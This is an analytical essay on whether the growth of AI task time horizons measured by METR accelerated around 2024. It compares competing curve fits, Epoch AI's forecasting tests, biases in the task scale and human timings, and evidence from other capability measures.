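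The table also shows that the date of the change is very uncertain. In the longer series, F is above 7.5 for every break date from early 2024 to the end of the year, and even a break in March 2023 fits much better than a single line. A one-off jump or a gradual curve could also produce high F values across so many dates, so rejecting a constant rate does not establish that there was a sharp break.

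## A break, a jump or a gradual curve

By the end of 2025, a single straight line fit the record-setting models since 2019 poorly, but several patterns could replace it. Horizons may have switched to a faster rate of growth on some date, they may have jumped once and then continued at the old rate, or their growth may have been speeding up gradually all along. Any of these would make a line fitted from 2024 steeper than one fitted from 2019, but they imply different rates of growth now.

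### The rival curves

In the equations below, y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon and t is the release date in years, so slopes are in doublings per year. The straight line is y = a + bt. Its main rivals are:

- **A change of slope:** y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − d). Growth speeds up by c doublings a year on date d and stays at the new rate.
- **A one-off jump:** y = a + bt before date d, and y = a + bt + J from then on. Horizons gain J doublings at once, but the slope stays the same.
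- **Separate lines:** y = a₁ + b₁t for ordinary models and y = a₂ + b₂t for *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. This allows both a jump and a new slope, and it sorts models by type instead of by date.
- **A quadratic:** y = a + bt + ct². Growth speeds up by 2c doublings a year every year, and no date is special. An exponential, y = a + b × e^(ct), has a similar shape but eventually bends upwards faster.
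- **A hyperbola:** y = a + b/(t₀ − t). The horizon becomes infinite on date t₀.

Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI that could do everything an expert can do, however long it took the expert, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

The table shows these curves fitted to the TH1 horizons of the sixteen record-setting models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Here, o1-preview, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every later record-setter count as reasoning models. The BIC column shows how much better each curve fits than the straight line, after the penalty for extra parameters. The last column shows each curve extended by two years for comparison.

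| Curve | Sum of squared gaps | BIC lead | Doubling time in Nov 2025 | Horizon in Nov 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.16 | – | 197 days | 32 hours |
| One-off jump | 2.77 | 4.4 | 216 days | 30 hours |
| Separate lines | 2.32 | 7.2 | 137 days | 155 hours |
| Change of slope | 2.11 | 8.8 | 134 days | 173 hours |
| Quadratic | 2.35 | 9.8 | 140 days | 182 hours |
| Hyperbola | 2.26 | 10.4 | 132 days | 335 hours |

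Every alternative fits better than the straight line, and the four that allow faster growth today fit about equally well. The odds favoring the best of those four over the worst are only about 5 to 1, even assuming the models' errors are independent, which they aren't. The one-off jump fits less well, with odds of about 9 to 1 against it compared with the change of slope, which is reason to doubt it but not to rule it out.

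The hyperbola fits well because it bends gently upwards over the years that the data cover. The quadratic bends in much the same way without ever becoming infinite, so the hyperbola's narrow lead is not a reason to expect an infinite horizon. The best-fitting date for the hyperbola to become infinite is around 2039, but any date from 2034 to 2044 scores within about three points of that. METR's results page reports that a hyperbola fits much worse than an exponential, but that comparison used data from 2019 to March 2025 and fitted the horizons themselves, not their logarithms.

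The quadratic's doubling time shortens gradually, from about a year at GPT-2's release to 163 days at GPT-4o's and 140 days at Opus 4.5's. Greenblatt's steadily shortening estimates could come from a curve like this just as easily as from a sudden change.

Analysts who assume a sudden change disagree about its date and size. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations*, a post on LessWrong, compared three curves using the Akaike information criterion, which is similar to BIC but penalizes extra parameters differently. The hinged line scored best, followed by the quadratic and then the straight line. The best-fitting hinge was in March 2024 for 50% horizons and April 2024 for 80% horizons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* instead put the change in October 2024 and its size at 40%. For the sixteen record-setting models, the slope rises by 68% in May 2024.

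Sorting the models by type creates a different problem, because the trend seems to speed up before reasoning models appear. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* places the best-fitting hinge months before o1-preview, the first reasoning model, so several non-reasoning models are already on the faster segment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, is in the fast period when models are split by date but in the slow group when they are split by type. The post still treats the separate lines for the two types as good evidence that reasoning was responsible for the speedup.

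### Epoch AI's forecasting contest

In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they forecast. It measured each curve's error over the six months after a cut-off date, then moved the cut-off forward by one model and repeated the test.

Epoch AI compared eight curves: a straight line, a hinged line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a quadratic, an exponential, a hyperbola, a power law, y = a + b(t + t₀)^p with p above 1, and y = a + t(b + c ln t), which speeds up only slowly. The hinged line could revert to a straight one when the straight line had the better BIC. Epoch AI allowed the five smooth curves to bend only upwards, so the exercise could compare kinds of acceleration but was not a good way to look for a slowdown.

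For METR's measure, the data began in 2023 and the first cut-off was in January 2024, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to at least four or five points. It then averaged each curve's errors over all the cut-offs.

Epoch AI also calculated errors for the next release alone and for periods of three, nine and twelve months. It chose six months as the main test period in advance, so it could not pick whichever period gave the most striking result. Six months is long enough to count as forecasting, and a much longer period would have left few cut-offs to test.

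The separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures that showed acceleration, including METR's horizon. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not "pin down a precise growth rate".

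The record-setters on TH1 suggest a somewhat smaller change. From GPT-4 on, the doubling time is 259 days for ordinary models and 137 days for reasoning models, so the slope for reasoning models is 1.9 times as steep. At o1-preview's release, the reasoning line is only about 23% above the line for ordinary models. Starting with GPT-2 lowers the ratio to 1.6, because ordinary models improved faster before GPT-4 than after it. The "two to three times" figure therefore depends partly on comparing reasoning models with ordinary models from a period of slower improvement.

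The separate lines also had an advantage in the comparison, because they used each model's type as well as its release date, while every other curve used release dates alone. Nobody forecasting in January 2024 could have fitted a line to reasoning models, since none existed. The result is good evidence that separating reasoning models from others helps describe what happened, but weaker evidence that someone could have used the distinction to predict the acceleration.

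### How Epoch AI decided which curves were close

With so few models, a curve could rank first because of one lucky prediction. Epoch AI therefore removed one model at a time and checked whether another curve ranked above the original top curve. Any curve that did so in at least 5% of these trials also counted as "best-performing".

That test is easy to pass. A series of fifteen models has fifteen trials, each almost 7% of the total, so a curve qualifies if it comes first in just one. A curve's place in the set can therefore depend on a single model, and it doesn't mean the curve has a 5% chance of being correct.

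The procedure identifies fragile rankings, but it isn't a formal test. It can't show how often a wrong curve ranks first by chance, because the trials share nearly all their data, as do the successive forecasts, and an unusually strong model affects the errors at several cut-offs. It also doesn't give the probability that any curve is right.

### Four trajectories that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, went further than Epoch AI and reached the conclusion stated in its title. It combined METR's two steps in a single Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and uses the data to narrow those ranges.

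The model gives each AI an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take. Two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, whereas METR's formula treats them as equally hard. Ability follows one of four paths over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a saturating curve that levels off at a ceiling. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

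The author compared the paths by estimating how well each would predict an observation left out of the fit. Each path's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the actual outcomes. On TH1.1, the four scores were within about six points of one another, which the author treated as a tie. The four paths also predicted success rates with almost equal accuracy.

The paths diverge beyond the data. The table gives the average date at which each path reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

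| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The first three curves give dates that differ by ten months for the nearer threshold and by more than two and a half years for the further one. The saturating curve fits the past data equally well but almost never reaches either threshold. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

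The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the range assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about it. Kwa similarly wrote in a METR note on the limits of time horizons that there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, but little data on how much faster. In one forecasting model, changing that assumption alone can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

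### Why the two analyses are compatible

Epoch AI found that a straight line from 2023 predicted worse than several accelerating curves, while the reanalysis found that a straight line fitted about as well as anything else. Both used TH1.1, but they scored the curves differently, which partly explains why their results seem to conflict.

The reanalysis leaves out one observation at a time, which doesn't test forecasting. When it leaves out a model's result on one task, that model's other results and those of models released before and after it still show how capable the model is, so the shape of the long-run path makes little difference to the prediction. The shape matters much more in Epoch AI's test, which removed every model released after a certain date.

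The starting date also affects how well a straight line fits. According to the reanalysis, the bend comes roughly where the TH1.1 data begin. Most of the data therefore come from after the bend, so a straight line through them is close to the recent trend and can fit well even if growth was slower before. Adding the older TH1 models produced a visible kink that a single smooth trend did not follow well, although the scores were still within about three points of one another. In the comments, a METR researcher guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period.

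The reanalysis did not rule out acceleration either. Its power law could have bent upward or downward, and the data favoured an upward bend and gave no support to slower-than-exponential growth. But the reanalysis could not distinguish a slight bend from no bend over a short period.

The author wanted to try a hinged line but skipped it because the fits took too long. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, later added one. The break was in early 2024, and the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. When Korenblit combined the hinged and straight lines in the proportions that predicted best, the hinged line got 64% of the weight. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win", which seems right. The nearly eightfold change in slope is much larger than any other estimate, probably in large part because growth was slow between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

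The reanalysis treats human task times as exactly known, which is a weakness. ErnestScribbler later found that uncertainty in those times hardly affects the doubling time, but did not compare different curves in that check. An error that grows with task length could still make a straight trend look bent.

Someone can therefore be fairly confident that horizons grew faster after 2024 than before 2023 without knowing which curve they followed. That comparison needs only an average rate for each period. Identifying the curve requires evidence of how the rate changed between and after those periods, which only a few models provide.

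### How a jump can look like a faster trend

The one-off jump deserves more attention than it would get from its BIC score alone, because, of the competing explanations, it would make the recent doubling time most misleading. Kwa and colleagues wrote that training models to carry out long sequences of actions may speed up growth permanently, but that the gains of 2024 and 2025 could also be "a one-time boost from picking low-hanging fruit".

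Suppose horizons double every seven months and companies release a record-setting model every two months for a year. Between the fourth and fifth models, someone discovers a training method that makes every later model's horizon twice as long as it would have been, without changing the underlying rate of growth.

| Month of release | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
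| Horizon without the jump (minutes) | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 27 | 33 |
| Horizon with the jump (minutes) | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 44 | 54 | 66 |

Without the jump, the fitted slope is 1/7 of a doubling per month. The jump raises the last three models by one doubling each. They are two, four and six months after the average date, which adds up to 12, and the squared distances of all seven models add up to 112. The jump therefore adds 12/112, or 3/28, to the slope:

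1/7 + 3/28 = 1/4

The fitted doubling time is exactly four months, although horizons doubled every seven months both before and after the jump. Extending the fitted line for another year predicts a horizon of 9.2 hours, but the true horizon would be 3.6 hours.

A jump has less effect on a fit that covers a longer period. If the same jump came in the middle of six years of releases, one every two months, the fitted doubling time would be 6.1 months. A jump would therefore change a fit that starts in 2024 much more than one that starts in 2019.

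METR's data contain a plausible jump of about this size. The one-off jump that best fits the sixteen record-setters is almost exactly one doubling, and the doubling time is 216 days both before and after it. Placing the jump at o1 in December 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 or o3 in April 2025 gives nearly the same fit.

### What would tell a jump from a lasting change

The most direct test is to fit a line only to models released after the supposed jump. In the example, that line would give a doubling time of seven months, whereas it would still give four months if the slope had really changed.

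For METR's data, that test is inconclusive so far. Across the five record-setting models from o3 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon has a doubling time of 171 days, between the old rate and the recent one. But with only five models over seven months, the 95% interval runs from about 85 days to no growth.

A one-off jump should also affect the fitted doubling time less as new models are released. In the example, adding a second year of releases lengthens the doubling time from 4.0 months to 5.2. Something similar happened during 2025, when later models slightly lengthened the doubling time measured from GPT-4o on. But the estimates shortened again in 2026, which is evidence against a one-off jump. That evidence is weaker because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

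Opus 4.6 also gives some direct evidence. The one-off jump fitted to earlier models predicts a horizon of 3.7 hours for it, and the four accelerating curves predict between 5.1 and 5.7 hours. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 fits the accelerating curves better. This result can't distinguish between the four curves, because their predictions are within about 12% of one another and the interval is so wide.

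Better measurements would settle this faster than more models would. Seven record-setting models spread evenly over a year, each typically within 0.3 doublings of the trend, would give the estimated growth rate a margin of error of about 0.9 doublings a year. That is enough to distinguish a seven-month doubling time from a four-month one, since the two differ by 1.3 doublings a year. If the models were typically within only 0.9 doublings of the trend, roughly the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon, the margin would be 2.6 doublings a year, and the data would be nearly useless for telling the two apart.

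There could also be more than one change. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes a scenario in which the speed-up is temporary and the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. November's estimate shows no sign of a slowdown, although a line fitted over several years can hide a recent one. By contrast, METR found a further acceleration on Anthropic's own capability index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If time horizons also accelerated further, a single break in 2024 would be the wrong description, and a continuing curve or a second break would be more likely.

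A lasting change of slope and a gentle curve will be the hardest pair to tell apart. The hinged line and the quadratic fitted to the sixteen record-setters differ by only about 5% in November 2027, two years after the last of those models. Even in November 2030, they differ by a factor of about 4.5, or a little over two doublings.

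## Whether the task scale could create the acceleration

Doubling times measure progress in doublings of task length. A straight line on METR's plot means steady progress only if each doubling makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. If some doublings add less difficulty than others, models that improve at a constant pace will seem to speed up as they pass through them.

Claims about the size of an improvement need an *interval scale*, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. This is probably right, so someone could always straighten a bend in the trend by choosing a different scale. But we can estimate how distorted METR's scale would have to be to create the acceleration. On TH1, the slope through the eleven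 record-setting models from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 is 1.7 times the slope through the five before them. For AI to have progressed at a constant pace, each doubling of task length above about ten minutes would have to add only about 60% as much difficulty as each doubling below it.

### An easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's scale does contain a distortion, though not quite that one. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. METR's formula assumes that a model's log-odds of success fall by the same amount with every doubling of human time. They replaced that assumption with a flexible curve, f:

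log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂(human time))

The curve f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for AI. It is the same for every model, and it can rise quickly or slowly but never fall. In a fuller version, tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. The flexible curves did better than a straight-line version on all twelve accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the curves almost coincide.

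Suppose models' ability rises by one unit every six months. Each doubling of task length requires one more unit of ability, except on a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where one unit covers all 3.9 doublings. The horizon then takes a year to grow from 30 seconds to 2 minutes, six months to reach 30 minutes, and another two years to reach 8 hours. On METR's plot, this would look like a one-off jump in progress, with the horizon doubling about every seven weeks on the flat stretch and every six months before and after it.

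### Whether the easy stretch explains the 2024 speed-up

At first, the timing seems to suggest that the task scale could have created the acceleration. GPT-4 was the first record-setting model in the flat stretch, with a TH1 horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and o1 was the first beyond it, at 41 minutes in December 2024. The first four models in the fit that starts with GPT-4o are all in that stretch. Between GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every 96 days.

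But models had already been in that stretch for 14 months when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and progress during those months was unusually slow. From GPT-4 to the October 2024 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every 240 days, slower than the long-run trend. From that Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it doubled every 121 days. An easy stretch should have made the horizon double faster in the first period than in the second.

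Another test is to give doublings between 2 and 30 minutes less weight and see whether the acceleration disappears. The table does this for the sixteen record-setting models on TH1, with separate trend lines before and after the start of 2024. One unit is the difficulty of a doubling outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

| Weight of a doubling between 2 and 30 minutes | Units a year before 2024 | Units a year from 2024 | Ratio |
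|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.66 | 2.78 | 1.7 |
| Half | 1.45 | 2.44 | 1.7 |
| None | 1.24 | 2.09 | 1.7 |

Excluding progress within the easy stretch of the task scale barely changes the size of the speed-up. The older models' progress ends in that stretch and the newer models' progress starts there, so the exclusion slows measured progress in both periods by about the same proportion. It would matter more for a comparison with GPT-3.5, because the easy stretch may account for part of the ninefold gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

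Nguyen and Fithian do not attribute the speed-up to the flat stretch. They call the exponential growth "entirely empirical" and write that they do not challenge it. They do not discuss a change of slope in 2024.

One of their results suggests that METR's plot largely avoids the problem. They plotted each model's estimated ability, α, in place of its horizon. After they rescaled the abilities to METR's units, the two plots were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. The horizons run from about 4 minutes to about 16 hours, so the typical gap between the two measures is only about 0.15 of a doubling, or roughly 10%. That is too small to make steady progress look like a large acceleration.

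The match holds even though METR's formula is wrong about the tasks in the flat stretch. This is because METR fits each curve to a model's results on every task, from seconds to many hours long. Tasks in the flat stretch are only part of that evidence, and the formula fits a straight line through them. METR's horizon is therefore close to a measure of overall ability expressed in minutes, which makes it less accurate as a horizon but better for judging whether progress has sped up.

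The flat stretch also helps explain why the looser curve in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* put o1-preview's horizon at more than twice METR's figure. When success rates barely fall between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a small difference in results can move the 50% point a long way.

TH1.1 has no results for models older than GPT-4, so the comparison of abilities is stronger evidence for the bend between 2023 and later years than for the contrast with 2019 to 2022.

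Progress beyond 30 minutes is the most direct evidence. The seven record-setters from o1 to Opus 4.5 all have horizons above the flat stretch, and a line through them gives a doubling time of 147 days on TH1. This is well below the old rate of seven months but a little longer than the 131 days for the series from GPT-4o, so the flat stretch may have slightly shortened the early estimates. With only seven models, though, the 95% interval runs from about 110 to 220 days, which just includes the old rate.

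Adding Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is 2.4 times that of Opus 4.5, shortens the doubling time to 121 days, with an interval of 90 to 183 days. This interval would rule out a return to the old rate if the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon were as reliable as those for the other models.

### How wrong task times can halve a doubling time

Errors in the human times can also distort the scale. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent frontier models on METR's own tasks. They attributed at least part of the difference to underestimated human times, especially for the easier problems.

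Those times are estimates by software engineers, who sorted the problems into broad brackets while imagining someone who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors start without that knowledge. Leaving out the time it takes to understand a project reduces the estimate for a quick repair by a much larger proportion than the estimate for a long one.

Suppose the estimates of task length leave out the 16 minutes a newcomer needs to understand the code. Two models released a year apart have true horizons of 20 and 80 minutes, which is two doublings, or one every six months. Without the 16 minutes, their measured horizons are 4 and 64 minutes, which is four doublings, or one every three months. The omission removes four-fifths of the shorter time but only a fifth of the longer one, which makes the trend line twice as steep.

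An error in the labels could therefore create the whole gap between the seven-month and four-month estimates. METR's tasks are less vulnerable to this error because METR timed people on most of them. The SWAA times have a similar flaw, but it mainly affects estimates for models from before 2023, so it would hide a later acceleration rather than create one.

### Errors in METR's own human times

ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans can change the horizons a lot but changes the doubling time by less than 10%. Accounting for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%.

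Errors in the human times could create the acceleration only if they grew with task length. Between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, the fitted line rises by about 4.3 doublings, while the long-run rate would have produced 2.7. To account for the difference, METR would have to have overstated the times of five-hour tasks about threefold relative to ten-minute ones. Individual tasks may well be that far off, but nearly all the long ones would have to be wrong in the same direction.

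ErnestScribbler could not test for the bias from having stronger people do the harder tasks. This bias depends on task length, but correcting for it would make the speed-up larger. Strong testers finish long tasks sooner than typical professionals would, so the recorded times are too short and the newest models' horizons are too low. If the people on five-hour tasks were 50% faster than those on ten-minute tasks, the correction would shorten the doubling time from 131 days to about 115.

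The bias could also run the other way. METR writes that its contractors on software tasks had more experience than those on machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. If most of the longer tasks are in those two fields, less experienced people may have set the longest times on the scale. METR could settle this by publishing which testers attempted which tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for that data.

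Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length have less effect on the slope. The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that ignoring these differences makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long, because hard tasks lower a model's average success more than easy ones raise it. But the correction shifts the whole series down and moves forecast dates by no more than about a year.

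Redefining the horizon can change the slope far more than correcting the times does. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with METR's human testers, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. It defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

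The difference comes partly from the geometry. If a model's log-odds of success are α − βx and the humans' are a − bx, where x is the logarithm of task length, the two lines cross at

x = (α − a) / (β − b)

Each unit of ability moves METR's horizon by 1/β and the crossing point by 1/(β − b). Because the two lines are nearly parallel, a small improvement moves their crossing point a long way. If β is 0.6 and b is 0.43, the crossing point moves about three and a half times as fast as METR's horizon, which is roughly the published difference.

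The two doubling times describe different quantities, so the shorter one does not mean that AI is improving three and a half times as fast as METR reports. If b and β are constant, the new definition would also speed up the whole series by the same factor, so it would not create a bend in 2024.

### The top of the scale

The scale is least reliable at the top, where the newest models are. According to Cotra, METR estimated that only 19 tasks in its set would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably.

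METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours makes sense because the longest task in TH1.1 takes about 30 hours, less than one doubling above that limit. With the typical β of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 37% of 30-hour tasks. METR therefore has no tasks that such a model would nearly always fail, and little evidence of how quickly its success rate falls beyond 16 hours.

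It is difficult to distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 32-hour one under those conditions. On a 16-hour task, a model with the shorter horizon should succeed 50% of the time and one with the longer horizon about 65%. With 19 tasks, the standard error of the success rate is about 11 percentage points, so the 15-point difference is only a little larger than the noise. Running each task more times adds limited information because a model tends to get the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

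The shape of METR's curve can also produce strange results at this end of the scale. In its research note on modelling choices, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This improved the model's record but cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

METR estimated the effect of noisy human times using a method called SIMEX, which adds extra noise to the data, measures how much the horizons grow, and extrapolates back to zero noise. Depending on which of four curves it used, Opus 4.6's adjusted horizon was between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Also excluding the public tasks reduced it to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. These estimates are rough, because adding a similar amount of noise increased horizons by anywhere from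 0% to 150%.

The effect on the trend is small, as with METR's other corrections. For the twelve record-setters from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, replacing the model's headline horizon with the noise-adjusted one lengthens the doubling time from 121 days to about 129. Also using only the private tasks for Opus 4.6 lengthens it to about 134 days.

The speed-up also appears without any of the doubtful measurements. METR found that noise in the human times had little effect on 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5. The ten record-setting models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all predate it, and their longest horizon is 2 hours 42 minutes. Their doubling time is 136 days, with a 95% interval of about 117 to 163. Problems at the top of the scale could therefore distort estimates of what happened in 2026, but they can't have created the faster rate already visible in 2025.

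### What longer tasks change

TH2's longer tasks should make estimates of the newest horizons depend less on guesses about tasks longer than 30 hours. Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, an account of the update based on reporting by The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. No task in TH1.1 is that long, so the older set could not have measured such a horizon directly.

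But longer tasks do not guarantee an even scale. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the time humans need beyond the current range. There could be another flat stretch or a steep one, and METR's standard straight-line formula would not detect either.

Cotra gives a good reason to expect difficulty to rise more slowly with length for very long tasks. A person can't easily divide an hour of debugging among several colleagues, but companies routinely break a project of several months into smaller jobs. If AI agents can do the same, then once they can reliably complete 80-hour tasks, they may be able to make progress on much longer projects without being much more capable, and horizons would grow very quickly. If each doubling beyond a working week required half as much improvement in ability as each doubling below it, steady improvement would halve the measured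 doubling time.

Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. METR's rules also exclude the simplest cases by counting a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. That distinction is harder to apply to a large software project, which is partly one piece of work and partly a collection of smaller ones. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take, which would give lower ratings to tasks that are long only because they involve a lot of work.

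Measured horizons also depend on the type of task. When Opus 4.6's measured horizon was only about 12 hours, agents had already written a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra attributes such successes to extremely precise specifications. TH2's open-ended tasks could be harder for AI than their length suggests. Measured horizons would be shorter if the task set had more of these tasks and longer if it had many well-specified projects.

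These effects could make the 3.6-month estimate from Kinniment and colleagues either too short or too long. Fitting Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve to the TH2 results would be a good way to check, if enough models attempted both the old and new tasks.

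## Reasoning models and evidence from other measures

METR chose the tasks behind every doubling time discussed so far, so the speed-up could be specific to those tasks. Other measures of AI capability can help check this and investigate what caused the speed-up. The main suspected cause is the introduction of reasoning models, which OpenAI began in September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini.

Several other measures also speed up in 2024, mainly in mathematics and programming, but they cover many of the same models as METR's data. Ordinary models were already improving quickly for months before September, which weakens the case that reasoning models started the speed-up.

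### The break in the capability index

The most useful comparison is an index that does not involve task lengths at all. Ho and colleagues gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 published scores using

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. No benchmark has to cover the whole period. If some models took both an old, easy benchmark and a newer, harder one, their scores connect the two, and chains of such overlaps put models from different years on one scale. Release dates play no part in the fit, so nothing in the method forces capability to rise steadily or to speed up.

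Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, a 1.95-fold speed-up, just short of Ho and colleagues' threshold of two. Whether the result falls just below or just above the threshold matters little, because the procedure often produces false positives. When they ran it on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the noisiest cases. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

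Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), so the doubling time in years is ln 2 / (3.69 × the yearly rise in C). The two rates therefore give doubling times of about 195 days before the break and 100 days after it. These figures are close to METR's, partly because the conversion was fitted to METR's own horizons. The ratio between the two rates does not depend on the conversion.

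Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using 17 record-setting models released from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI put the break at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the index supports some acceleration, but its size is uncertain.

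The difference in BIC multiplies the odds favoring the hinged line over a single line by 5.7, a little more than the factor of 3.6 from METR's twelve record-setting models up to o3. In 2,000 resampled data sets, the hinged line had the better BIC about 80% of the time. This is decent but far from overwhelming evidence for the hinged line. The exact figures are not final, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch to a Bayesian method of calculating the index in November 2026, after these estimates were made.

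### Mathematics, WeirdML and other domains

When Epoch AI compared curves in April 2026, it tested two measures besides the capability index and METR's horizons. The first was an index of mathematical ability that combined results on school competition problems with results on FrontierMath, a set of much harder questions. Like the capability index and METR's horizons, it showed strong evidence of acceleration relative to a straight line from 2023.

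The second was WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. It showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's rules may explain this. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, and companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such limits.

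The result could also be a failure to detect a real change. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and Epoch AI's first forecast for it started from January 2025, after o1 was released. The first forecast for METR's horizons started a year earlier. A straight line can predict later results much more easily when the earliest data used to fit it already include some reasoning models.

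Even so, the one measure without a speed-up is also the one that developers had the least reason to train for, which weakens the case for a general acceleration. Software can check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for a wider range of subjects using nine existing benchmarks. It relied mostly on published scores and ran no new experiments. Horizons in science questions, competition mathematics and programming were about 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software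 doubled only about every 20 months.

Many of these doubling times are rough. To convert a score into a horizon, METR needs β, the parameter in its success curve that describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Where a benchmark reported only overall scores, METR assumed its usual value of 0.6. If a model's success rate on tasks of similar length rises from 50% to 80%, its log-odds rise by 1.39. That equals 2.3 doublings of the horizon if β is 0.6, but only 1.2 doublings if β is 1.2. A wrong value of β can therefore halve or double the measured rate of progress. METR found that on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, the assumed value made growth look steeper than the detailed results did.

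Missing models can have a similar effect. The earliest LiveCodeBench result in METR's comparison came from Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, and METR thought the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better. Starting from a weak model makes later progress look faster. METR also points out that companies and researchers may choose benchmarks in areas where they expect quick progress.

The bigger limitation is that most of the series were too short to show how fast horizons grew before 2024, and therefore whether growth has sped up since. METR found exponential or slightly faster than exponential growth in every domain it examined. The comparison makes it less likely that a four-month doubling time is peculiar to METR's tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the doubling time was once seven months.

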